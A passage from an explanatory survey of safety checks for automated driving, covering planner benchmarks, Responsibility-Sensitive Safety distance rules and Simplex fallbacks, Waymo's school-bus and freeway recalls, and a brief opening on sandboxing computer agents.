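A hand-written rule can plan the car's trajectory or check one from another source. PDM-Closed does both, using the Intelligent Driver Model to plan and a check to decide when to make an emergency stop. A checking rule needs to encode much less about driving because it only has to detect a coming collision. However, it can't plan a way around a crashed lorry, so the car may be left waiting behind it.

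Mosaic separates checking trajectories for safety from choosing between them. At each step, PDM-Closed and a learned planner called FlowDrive* each propose a trajectory. A shared check rejects any that would cause a collision within two seconds, assuming other road users keep their speed and direction. A scoring function chooses between the remaining proposals, and if none remain, the car brakes at 8 m/s². Le Large and colleagues tested the parts separately on Val14 with reactive traffic.

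| Set-up | Score | At-fault collisions in 1,118 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Both planners, no check | 92.8 | 40 |
| PDM-Closed with the shared check | 92.4 | 17 |
| FlowDrive* with the shared check | 93.4 | 15 |
| Both planners with the shared check | 94.2 | 16 |

The check prevented most of the collisions and worked about equally well for the hand-written and learned planners. Choosing between the two planners raised the score but did not affect collisions. Each planner originally had its own check, which worked only below 5 m/s and braked half as hard. In that form, each planner caused 25 collisions. At interPlan's accident sites, each planner scored zero on its own, but together they scored 29.8.

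Mosaic's check can be reused with any planner that outputs a trajectory, much as a barrier filter can with any controller. Waymo's robotaxis also pair a learned planner with a checking layer. But Mosaic's check has no guarantee, unlike the proved following distances in formal rules for cars. It also assumes that vehicles keep a constant speed and direction, which is wrong when one turns suddenly.

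A rule can correct a trajectory after it is planned and before it is checked. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a hand-designed layer to a learned planner called VAD without retraining it. The layer adjusts VAD's trajectory to balance progress against conflicts with other road users, and limits speed when something is close ahead. On 220 simulated routes, the driving score rose from 42.3 to 55.9 and collisions fell from 117 to 97. The car also completed more of each route (71.5%, up from 55.7%), so collisions per unit of route fell by roughly a third.

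### Sixteen textbook planners on imperfect perception

Until recently, nearly all the evidence for complete hand-written planners came from tests with perfect perception. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, November 2026) tested them on the output of UniAD, a neural system that turns camera images into a trajectory. UniAD detects objects, predicts their movements and marks out the drivable road before its learned planner chooses where to go. The study left all of UniAD running and replaced only its final trajectory, so any difference in driving came from the planner. The replacement planners had no detailed map.

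The tests used the simulator described in *HUGSIM* (2024), which turns recordings of real drives into three-dimensional scenes and produces new camera images as the test car moves. Look used 436 scenarios, most of which add other cars that stand still, cross, approach or steer at the test car. A run ends at the first collision, and the driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by an average score for safety and comfort.

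Look built sixteen planners by combining four ways to find a path with four ways to decide how to drive along it. The best one used hybrid A*, which searches for a route made of short arcs that a car can steer and checks that the whole car fits past stationary obstacles. An optimiser then adjusts the steering and acceleration over the next three seconds, comparing the car's position at each moment with UniAD's forecasts for moving vehicles. It starts from several guesses, including one that brakes, and keeps the best collision-free trajectory.

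Look tuned each planner's settings on 120 scenes from another dataset, nuScenes, and used them unchanged in HUGSIM. Nine of the sixteen planners scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven scored lower. The best planner raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. The table shows its gain by type of added car, with standard errors.

| Added car | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
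| Standing still | 45.4 | 26.6 | 18.8 ± 4.2 |
| Approaching head-on | 30.3 | 12.5 | 17.8 ± 4.1 |
| Crossing | 37.1 | 22.0 | 15.1 ± 8.0 |
| Driving the same way | 54.9 | 44.0 | 10.8 ± 3.4 |
| More than one type | 30.9 | 21.1 | 9.8 ± 5.4 |
| No added car | 67.4 | 59.3 | 8.1 ± 3.0 |
| Steering at the vehicle | 12.9 | 13.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios and the textbook planner in 13. The textbook planner's gain was 14.6 points where the two drove at similar speeds and only 4.0 where it drove much slower, so slower driving doesn't explain the gain. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs in total. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so UniAD had detected enough to avoid the crash. In 131 others, both planners hit a car, and Look could not determine whether perception or planning caused the crashes.

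These results suggest that the gain transfers to new places and to imperfect perception. Some HUGSIM scenes also come from nuScenes, but the gain was about as large on scenes from the Waymo and PandaSet datasets. It was smaller, at 6.5 points, on scenes from KITTI-360.

The settings transferred to HUGSIM, but the planners' ranking on nuScenes and nuPlan did not, so choosing the right planner in advance would have been harder. The sixteen planners averaged 33.5 on HUGSIM, only slightly above UniAD's score. The planner that had the lowest error on nuScenes and did best on nuPlan scored 34.9, a gain of less than two standard errors.

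The planners also failed against an adversarial car. UniAD did not forecast that the car would turn towards the planner's vehicle, so a planner that avoided the forecast positions could still be in the car's path. The faster learned planner sometimes escaped only because it had already driven past.

Some learned systems score higher than the best textbook planner. WA-JEPA reached 44.9 on the same 436 scenarios, and TerraTransfer++ reached 54.7 on a different version of the benchmark. These systems have their own perception and planners, so the scores don't show which part made the difference. UniAD dates from 2023, and Look notes that models with stronger learned planners might gain less from having those planners replaced.

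### What the simulators leave out

HUGSIM's score ignores driving direction, so a planner loses no points for using the oncoming lane to pass a parked car. nuPlan does penalise this, and the planner that won on HUGSIM scored 84.0 on nuPlan's Val14 with reactive traffic, compared with 90.4 for a textbook planner that follows the mapped route. Look's test added only cars, so it provides little evidence about cyclists or children.

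Some failures come from the simulator. Hallgarten and colleagues examined 51 Val14 scenarios in which PDM-Closed had scored below 60. In 20 of them, the car's starting position was off the road or too close to an obstacle, or an object suddenly appeared in front of it. In another eight, the simulated traffic did something unrealistically dangerous, such as running a red light. Le Large and colleagues judged that no planner could have avoided ten of Mosaic's 16 remaining collisions.

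These scores also cannot be converted into a crash rate on real roads. Val14 contains only about 4.7 hours of driving, so a planner that completed it with no collisions could still crash as often as about once every hour and a half in similar conditions (the 95% upper confidence bound). Longer simulations would tighten that bound, but only for traffic that behaves like the simulator's. In nuPlan, pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded movements even when a car is about to hit them.

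## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: formal distance rules for cars

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, argued in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) that test driving could never show that a self-driving car was safe enough. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and Mobileye wanted a rate a thousand times lower. It calculated that demonstrating this rate would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after every change to the planning software. Mobileye proposed proving properties of the car's decisions instead, an approach it called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

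They did not try to prove that the car would never crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if its neighbours swerve into it. The aim is a car that never causes a crash and can cope with other drivers' reasonable mistakes. RSS interprets the legal duty of care through five common-sense rules:

1. Do not hit the car ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way if another driver fails to give it.
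4. Take care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

To apply a rule in a particular situation, engineers write a safety condition and a proper response. The car must be able to check the condition immediately from current positions and speeds (Hasuo, 2022, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*). The proper response is a manoeuvre that keeps the car safe if the car starts it while the condition holds.

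### The minimum following distance

Suppose one car follows another in the same lane. In the worst case, the lead car brakes as hard as possible while the follower is still accelerating. The lead car, moving at *v*_f and braking at *b*_max, stops after *v*_f²/(2*b*_max). The follower starts at *v*_r and accelerates at *a* for a response time ρ, so it covers *v*_rρ + ½*a*ρ² before it brakes. By then it is moving at *v*_r + *a*ρ, and if it brakes at *b*_min it needs a further (*v*_r + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*_min) to stop. The gap must cover the difference:

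*d* = *v*_rρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*_r + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*_min) − *v*_f²/(2*b*_max),

or zero if this is negative.

If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b*_min = 4 m/s² and *b*_max = 8 m/s², the follower covers 10.25 m before braking and another 55.1 m while braking. The lead car stops in 25 m, so the follower must stay about 40 m behind, a gap that takes about two seconds to cover at that speed. If the follower can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs about 59 m.

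Emergency braking systems usually brake instead when the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, falls to about one or two seconds. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) gives the example of a car at 10 m/s behind another at 9.99 m/s. With a two-second threshold, the system would not brake until the gap was 2 cm. The RSS formula, with the parameters above, gives a minimum gap of 14 m.

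### The proof and its assumptions

While the gap is longer than *d*, the follower may drive freely. When the gap shrinks to *d*, the follower must begin its proper response. It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b*_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops too close to the car ahead, it must stay there. The follower cannot hit the lead car during this response, because *d* allows for the worst case. Afterwards it is either at a safe distance or stationary, so the same argument applies to the next dangerous moment and, by induction, to the whole drive.

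Like a barrier function, the rule works with any controller. In traffic, the car calculates a limit on its acceleration for each nearby vehicle and obeys the strictest one. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up for someone approaching from behind. If it did, a car might have to accelerate for the vehicle behind while braking for the one ahead.

The proof assumes that the lead car never brakes harder than *b*_max or rolls backwards, that the follower's brakes can deliver *b*_min, and that the follower knows the gap and both speeds. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found that the proof also depends on the follower having the weaker brakes. The formula compares only where the two cars stop. If the follower in the example brakes at 8 m/s² and the lead car at 4 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the follower takes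 half a second to start braking, and the gap shrinks by almost 1.9 m before the cars' speeds match, so a follower that started one metre behind would hit the lead car while both were still moving. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover such cases.

### Parameters for roads and local customs

The formula is the same in every country, but someone has to choose its parameters for each setting. Koopman and colleagues calculated distances for two cars travelling at 25 m/s, with a lead car that can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²). A follower that can brake at 0.6 g needs a gap of 40.5 m. On ice, where it may manage only 0.05 g, it needs 695 m, which would be impractical on dry roads.

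One proposal is to divide the operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions in which an automated vehicle may run) into many small regions, each with its own parameters and proof. "Flat and dry" might be one region and "possible ice" another. The car could still be wrong about which region it is in, for example on a bridge that has frozen before the road.

Response time also depends on the system. In the 20 m/s example, each extra tenth of a second of response time adds about 3 m to the safe distance. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the vehicle, where network delays could lengthen the response time.

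Parameters can reflect local custom as well as physics. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which analyses recordings of German motorways, sets *b*_min to 6 m/s² to match a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h, the rule gives 50 m and the formula about 48 m. A value chosen this way reflects what drivers consider normal, but the proof holds only if the car can brake that hard.

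### Caution and traffic flow

The follower cannot know how hard the car ahead can brake. Raising the assumed maximum, *b*_max, from 8 to 10 m/s² lengthens the gap in the 20 m/s example from 40 m to 45 m. With no upper limit, the follower must allow for the car ahead stopping instantly, and the gap grows to 65 m. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, notes that a car guaranteed never to hit the one ahead would have to assume that any vehicle might brake like a race car. Such a car would hold up traffic and annoy other drivers.

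Longer gaps reduce traffic flow. If cars are 5 m long, a lane moving at 20 m/s carries about 1,590 cars an hour with 40 m gaps and about 1,130 with 59 m gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the parameters. A regulator who chose a low *b*_max would accept some crashes in return for better traffic flow, and RSS provides no way to decide how many are acceptable.

### The Simplex architecture

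The following-distance rule can stop a car but cannot drive it to a destination. The Simplex architecture combines a capable but unverifiable advanced controller with a simple, verified baseline controller. The advanced controller, which may be a neural network, drives most of the time. A decision module monitors the situation and hands control to the baseline controller when necessary.

RSS fits this design closely. The decision module checks the safety condition, and if the condition is violated, the baseline controller carries out the proper response. The advanced controller resumes when the condition holds again with some margin.

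The handover has to come slightly early because the computer acts only once per control cycle. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) presents a decision module that hands over if two more cycles of full acceleration could break the condition. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) proves that Simplex keeps the baseline controller's safety guarantee even when nobody knows how the advanced controller works.

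The advanced controller can also be a person. *Vision Zero* proposes an assistance system that brakes gently as soon as a human driver gets too close. Based on assumed sensor reliability, the paper projects that the system could prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes. For comparison, it cites a study of real crashes in which cars with existing warning and emergency-braking systems had 64% fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries.

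### A new proof for each manoeuvre

A car with a fault may have to cross a lane of traffic to stop at a particular point on the hard shoulder. If it only keeps its distance from the car ahead, it may never get out of its lane. Kobayashi and colleagues describe an extension of RSS that divides this manoeuvre into four steps: preparing to merge, changing lane, moving onto the shoulder and stopping. Each step has its own condition and response, and engineers derive the conditions by working backwards from the goal. The last step requires at least *v*²/(2*b*_min) of road before the stopping point. The step before it requires that much road plus a safe distance from the car ahead in the middle lane.

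The proof for this manoeuvre assumes that the other cars keep a constant speed, which is a much stronger assumption than a limit on how hard they brake. Eberhart and colleagues therefore added the ordinary following rule as a second fallback. If another driver changes speed, the car stays safe but may not reach the shoulder.

Simulations of this arrangement with a prototype planner from Mazda produced no collisions. In one run, a car in the next lane braked for half a second just as the test car was accelerating to merge behind it. The test car braked in its own lane, then resumed the merge and reached the stopping point. When the other car braked for two seconds, the gap was no longer safe to enter, so the test car merged further back.

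Using a rule in the wrong situation can be dangerous. In *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023) cite a report that a simulated car guarded by an RSS software library drove dangerously at an intersection. They attribute this to the library applying essentially the rule for following another car. They wrote a program that derives a safety condition for a right turn across oncoming traffic, and the condition was safe in simulation without being overly cautious. An engineer still has to model the vehicles and choose the proper response.

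Hasuo points out that a proved rule stays proved, so the collection of rules can only grow, but the number of driving situations is huge. Where no rule exists, Simplex relies on the advanced controller alone. The existing rules may also need revision. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated part of RSS into a formal logic of obligations and showed that it allows a car to facilitate an accident.

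### A test in aggressive traffic

In *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Cao, Xu and colleagues compared an RSS safeguard with a learned one on a simulated three-lane highway. They made the other drivers aggressive, with preferred time gaps of only 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. They then used real driving data to estimate the collision rate in normal traffic.

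| Safeguard | Collisions in the test | Hard braking per 1,000 km | Estimated collisions per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | 61 | 92.6 | 8.0 |
| Learned | 54 | 58.3 | 4.8 |

Drivers who cut in abruptly break the second RSS rule, so the collisions do not contradict the RSS proof. The RSS safeguard was also limited to braking, while the learned one could steer. A difference of seven collisions could easily be due to chance, so the reduction in hard braking is the more convincing result.

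The learned safeguard still relied on RSS. Cao and colleagues let it intervene only when the gap was shorter than the RSS distance, to prevent needless interventions. The formula was therefore useful for ruling out danger, but braking whenever the gap fell below the RSS distance was too cautious for this traffic. The learned safeguard intervened more selectively, but it has no proof of safety.

### Errors in perception

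*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a car cannot be sure of obeying the first rule if its sensors miss the vehicle ahead. *Vision Zero* also acknowledges that perception mistakes and hardware failures can still cause accidents.

Weast, who worked for Mobileye's parent company Intel, replied that sensing errors matter only when they change what the safety rules require. Missing an object 50 m from the roadside, for example, does not change the proper response. For the errors that do matter, he proposed two independent sensing systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar, each able to drive the car alone. If each has a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours, he calculated, they will fail together once in 100 million hours. A fleet of 100 cars could test the 10,000-hour figure in a few months.

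This is a good reason to use separate sensors, but the calculation depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. Heavy rain or fog can affect cameras and lidar at the same time. If one in a hundred of the camera system's failures also disabled the other system, the two would fail together about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often as Weast calculated.

### RSS in testing and standards

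Researchers now often use RSS to judge other driving systems. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, describes RSS as widely adopted but its distances as intentionally conservative. It replaces them with shorter distances based on physical limits, to find situations that a car could get through safely but the tested controller does not. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses RSS as a secondary check on who was responsible for a conflict, after a main reference model that brakes more gradually, as human drivers do.

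Regulators have options besides RSS. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compares RSS with models based on UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. When the time to collision falls below a threshold that depends on speed, one of these models brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds.

The standard closest to Mobileye's proposal is IEEE 2846, which IEEE's working group on behavioural safety published in April 2022. For each of a set of scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions developers must consider about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour. The standard is technology-neutral, so developers can use RSS or another safety model. It excludes perception errors and does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. IEEE has since approved an amendment, 2846a-2025.

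Developers still need values for these assumptions, such as how hard a lead car might brake. IEEE 3321, a recommended practice, describes ways to find and validate suitable values for each context (IEEE, 2024). The companies building the cars therefore still make much of the choice that Mobileye wanted regulators to make.

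## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and drivers who meet it must generally wait until the arm goes back in. An engineer could write this rule in a few lines of code, if the car can recognise the lights and the arm. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs thousands of driverless taxis in American cities. In autumn 2025 some of them stopped for school buses and then drove on too early, in a few cases with children nearby.

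### A learned driver and a separate check

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a December 2025 blog post, describes a system built around one large neural network. One part of the network combines camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects and their properties, along with numerical codes that later parts use. Another part, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, helps with rare situations. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, the model can prompt the car to turn around even though the lane is clear. A third part uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories for the car.

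The full network is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller networks to reproduce its behaviour. A separate onboard layer checks the trajectories these smaller networks generate.

This arrangement resembles the Simplex architecture, but Waymo has not published enough to show how closely. Its post leaves out which properties the layer checks, what the car does when a trajectory fails the check, and how much of the layer engineers wrote by hand. The large network also produces signals for validating trajectories, so the check may depend partly on learned outputs.

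Hand-written knowledge is easier to see in the tests that Waymo runs before it releases new software. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that the company uses. For traffic law, Waymo interprets each applicable rule and turns it into requirements it can test, and the software must reach a minimum score in set scenarios. Another criterion limits improper stops and delays to other vehicles. Favarò and colleagues intend the criteria to suit any self-driving car design, but the traffic rules must be reinterpreted wherever the law differs.

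### Atlanta, Austin and the recall

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and drove away past the extended stop arm. NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, opened an inquiry on October 17 after a media report of the incident. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

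The school district in Austin, Texas, then sent Waymo a letter listing 19 incidents. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that in one of them, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating at the times when children board and leave buses. On November 24, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked whether Waymo had done so, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

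Waymo started installing a fix on November 5 and finished on November 17. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district's lawyer complained that five of the 19 violations came after a November 5 letter in which Waymo had offered reassurance about its software updates. Since the installation took twelve days, some of the cars involved in those five violations may still have had the old software.

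In early December Waymo announced a recall. The company considered its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall did not take any cars off the road. When Waymo filed it on December 10, all 3,067 affected vehicles already had the new software.

### Two requirements in conflict

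Waymo explained the defect in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The failure had four steps:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. The software concluded that the car might be impeding the bus or another "priority vehicle", a category that includes public buses.
3. It decided that the car should move to get out of the way.
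4. The car drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its arm.

The features for staying out of the way of priority vehicles predated the defect. The defect began with a software release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as impeding a priority vehicle.

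The requirement to stay stopped for the bus therefore conflicted with the requirement not to impede priority vehicles. Waymo set the order between them in new software, which does not prioritize getting out of the way over staying stopped when a school bus has its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The release also included other school bus improvements, which the filing does not list.

Waymo's filing refers to "features" without stating whether engineers coded them or a network learned them, so it does not establish that two hand-written rules conflicted. The filing also does not mention the onboard validation layer, so it is unclear whether that layer checks for a bus's signals. Waymo states that the sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions kept working as the cars drove past. A check that looked only for collisions would not have rejected a clear path past a bus.

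The sequence also shows why a safety requirement must be retested when another part of the system changes. Testing each requirement separately could easily have missed the problem, because it appeared only when the car's software treated both requirements as applicable.

A coded rule that kept the car stationary whenever it detected an extended stop arm would have blocked these departures, regardless of the predictions. The rule would still need exceptions, for example when the arm is stuck or a police officer waves the car through. Someone would have to decide who may grant an exception, and the person granting it could be wrong.

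### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that was picking up students. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends safety improvements. At about 7:55 a.m., the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which was on the other side of an undivided road. The car sent a question to a human assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

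If Waymo's account of the installation is right, the car had the latest version of the remedy. It stopped, but then acted on a false statement about the bus. The airline's refund check can fail in the same way if the flight record is out of date. A rule that kept the car stopped when its camera images conflicted with what the assistant said might have helped, but a better rule about priorities would not have.

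Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning were ordinary passenger cars with human drivers. Four passed while the Waymo car was waiting, and the fifth followed it past.

NHTSA had already asked Waymo about these handovers in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent in early December. It requested the criteria that the software or a remote assistant uses to decide whether a car may proceed past a stopped bus, and asked how often each car had encountered a stopped bus.

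### The incidents after the fix

Austin's school district had documented 23 incidents by late January, and its spokesperson said violations had continued after the software update (Education Week, 2026). On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the regulator acted mainly because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

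Waymo replied that it had "made significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which quotes this reply, points out that a query is not a finding that the fix failed. It also notes that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

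Without the total number of incidents, readers can infer little from "most" about whether the cars improved. The defect was widespread for only about two months before the fix, and the period after the fix was probably much longer. Suppose NHTSA had found 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after it. Most would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate fell from ten to three.

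The incidents may also have different causes. NHTSA's information request covered any passing of a bus that was loading, unloading, or about to do either, which is much broader than the defect in the recall. The January incident in Austin would fall under the request, although the car set off because of a remote assistant's answer.

Waymo's statement about citations is also limited, because a car can break the law without anyone issuing a ticket. Waymo found the first known case of the defect by monitoring its fleet, and that case led to no citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. The evidence shows that the November update did not end illegal passing, but not how much the update helped.

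### Limits on where the cars may drive

In 2026 Waymo responded to several other defects by narrowing its cars' operational design domain. The table compares these recalls with the school bus recall.

| Problem | Recall | Vehicles | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | New software |
| Flooded higher-speed roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | Limits based on weather and maps |
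| Freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | Restrictions on freeway driving |
| Closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway driving |

The flooding recall followed an incident on April 20, when an empty car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo added restrictions the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Waymo could do this before the cars' software was able to assess the water correctly.

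The construction-zone recall came after robotaxis drove into closed zones in the Phoenix area six times in April. In May, seven more drove between lane-closure cones near San Francisco, according to The Washington Times (2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explains that the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the zone, or both, which resembles its explanation in the school-bus filing. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) adds that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on new software.

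The software update began on June 16, according to a later listing of the recall, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. None caused a collision or injury. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) also describes a car that briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo then withdrew freeway trips across the country. A second recall, issued the same day as the first, covered cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

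Keeping cars off freeways is much more dependable than a software update that has to recognise every closure, because a car that never enters a freeway cannot drive into a closed freeway lane. Waymo can use the same maps and weather controls to exclude any other place or time that someone identifies as dangerous. However, an expert still has to choose the exclusions, and they can miss a flood that starts outside the forecast area. Each exclusion also reduces the number of trips the cars can make.

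Austin's school district had proposed a limit of this kind. School buses run at known times, so Waymo could have enforced the limit with little more than a clock and a map, but its taxis would have been off the road during busy parts of the morning and afternoon. Waymo's refusal therefore seems to have been a judgement about risk and service. One argument for refusing is that some passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead, who also pass stopped school buses. Whether that would have put children at more risk depends partly on how safe the robotaxis are overall.

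### Crash rates and broken rules

Waymo's crash figures are much better than its record with school buses would suggest. In December 2025, after well over 100 million driverless miles, Waymo reported a more than ten-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. Rivers notes that by autumn 2026 the company put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes a company statement that Waymo's cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers.

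These are the company's own figures, and a ratio alone does not show how Waymo chose the human drivers for comparison. Favarò and colleagues describe the general method in their release criteria. Waymo predicts the number of collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares it with a human rate adjusted to be comparable. The predictions combine real collisions with simulated outcomes of near misses. After release, the company checks them against what happens on the road.

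The adjustment matters because crash rates depend on where and when people drive. If Waymo's cars avoid freeways and floods, a fair human benchmark has to leave out those miles too. The crash record then covers only the cars' operational design domain, so a strong result on city streets would be little evidence of how safely they would drive on a freeway.

Even a perfect comparison would not reveal the school-bus problem, because Waymo reported no collisions linked to the defect. The company counted 12 citations related to it between September 25 and November 14, 2025. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles, but most of those miles involved no school bus. If, for illustration, a car met a stopped bus once every 10,000 miles, there would have been about one citation for every 120 encounters.

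For this reason, Favarò and colleagues want both overall crash rates and tests of behaviour in particular situations. Their criteria for traffic rules allow for success rates per encounter, which would be the most useful measure for school buses. NHTSA has requested the number of encounters, which would let it calculate such a rate.

The crash record still matters in judging whether the cars should be on the road. If the ten-fold figure is roughly right, replacing Waymo's trips with human driving would increase the number of serious injuries. But a good average can hide a situation that the car handles badly, so the record does not make it acceptable for a car to drive past children leaving a bus. In January 2026, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry after a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica.

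### The dispute over end-to-end driving

Some of Waymo's competitors want to rely even more on learning by using an end-to-end system, a single neural network that turns raw sensor data into steering commands without a separate stage for listing objects or checking a trajectory. In August 2026, Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told the news site Axios that "just pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety ..." (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*).

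Thirumalai's main reason was that even the largest models still hallucinate, and a car cannot undo a mistake, whereas a chatbot user can ask again. He also defended Waymo's use of lidar, radar and detailed maps alongside cameras. In Waymo's training experiments, cars could see far better with all three types of sensor than with any removed, and he argued that better AI cannot make up for what the sensors miss.

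Axios reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, by contrast, describe their systems as capable of humanlike reasoning. If they are right, a car could work out what to do in situations that no engineer had anticipated, and a company could expand without building as much for each new city. Some of Waymo's rivals consider detailed maps unnecessary, and Tesla also does without lidar and radar. This approach would be cheaper and quicker to deploy widely if it proved safe enough.

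The two designs differ less than the argument implies. Waymo also trains its large network end to end, so that driving errors can be used to correct the parts that process sensor data. The difference is that Waymo's network also produces an explicit list of objects and road features, which a separate layer can use to check a trajectory. Mosaic's collision check for simulated planners needs this kind of information.

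The school-bus recall offers evidence both for and against end-to-end systems. A company that uses one could point out that the defect came from an interaction between separate functions, and that Waymo's validation layer did not stop the cars from passing the buses. Waymo could reply that it identified the conflict within weeks and specified which requirement should take priority. A similar fault might be harder to find and correct in a network where only the steering command can be inspected. But the violations in the months after the fix weaken that reply, because identifying a cause did not let Waymo eliminate the problem.

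Thirumalai's claim about pure end-to-end systems would be stronger if Waymo published the results of its own tests of them. Axios points out that Waymo also has a commercial interest in safety standards that favour a long record of driving. The best evidence would come from end-to-end cars driving without a human driver on the same kinds of road, with crashes per mile and violations per school-bus encounter counted in the same way for every company.

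## General-purpose computer agents: isolation, permissions and data tracking

Unlike a robotaxi, which only drives, a general-purpose computer agent edits files, runs commands and browses the web. Its tasks can range from fixing a payment program to booking a hotel, so developers cannot write rules for every task in advance. They therefore use mechanisms that do not depend on knowing the task. These mechanisms limit what the agent can access, require a person to approve risky actions, keep earlier versions of files, and track where data came from.

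### Isolation, least privilege and undo

Developers isolate an agent by running it in a sandbox or on a separate machine, with copies of the files it needs and little or no network access. If the agent deletes those files, the originals remain intact.

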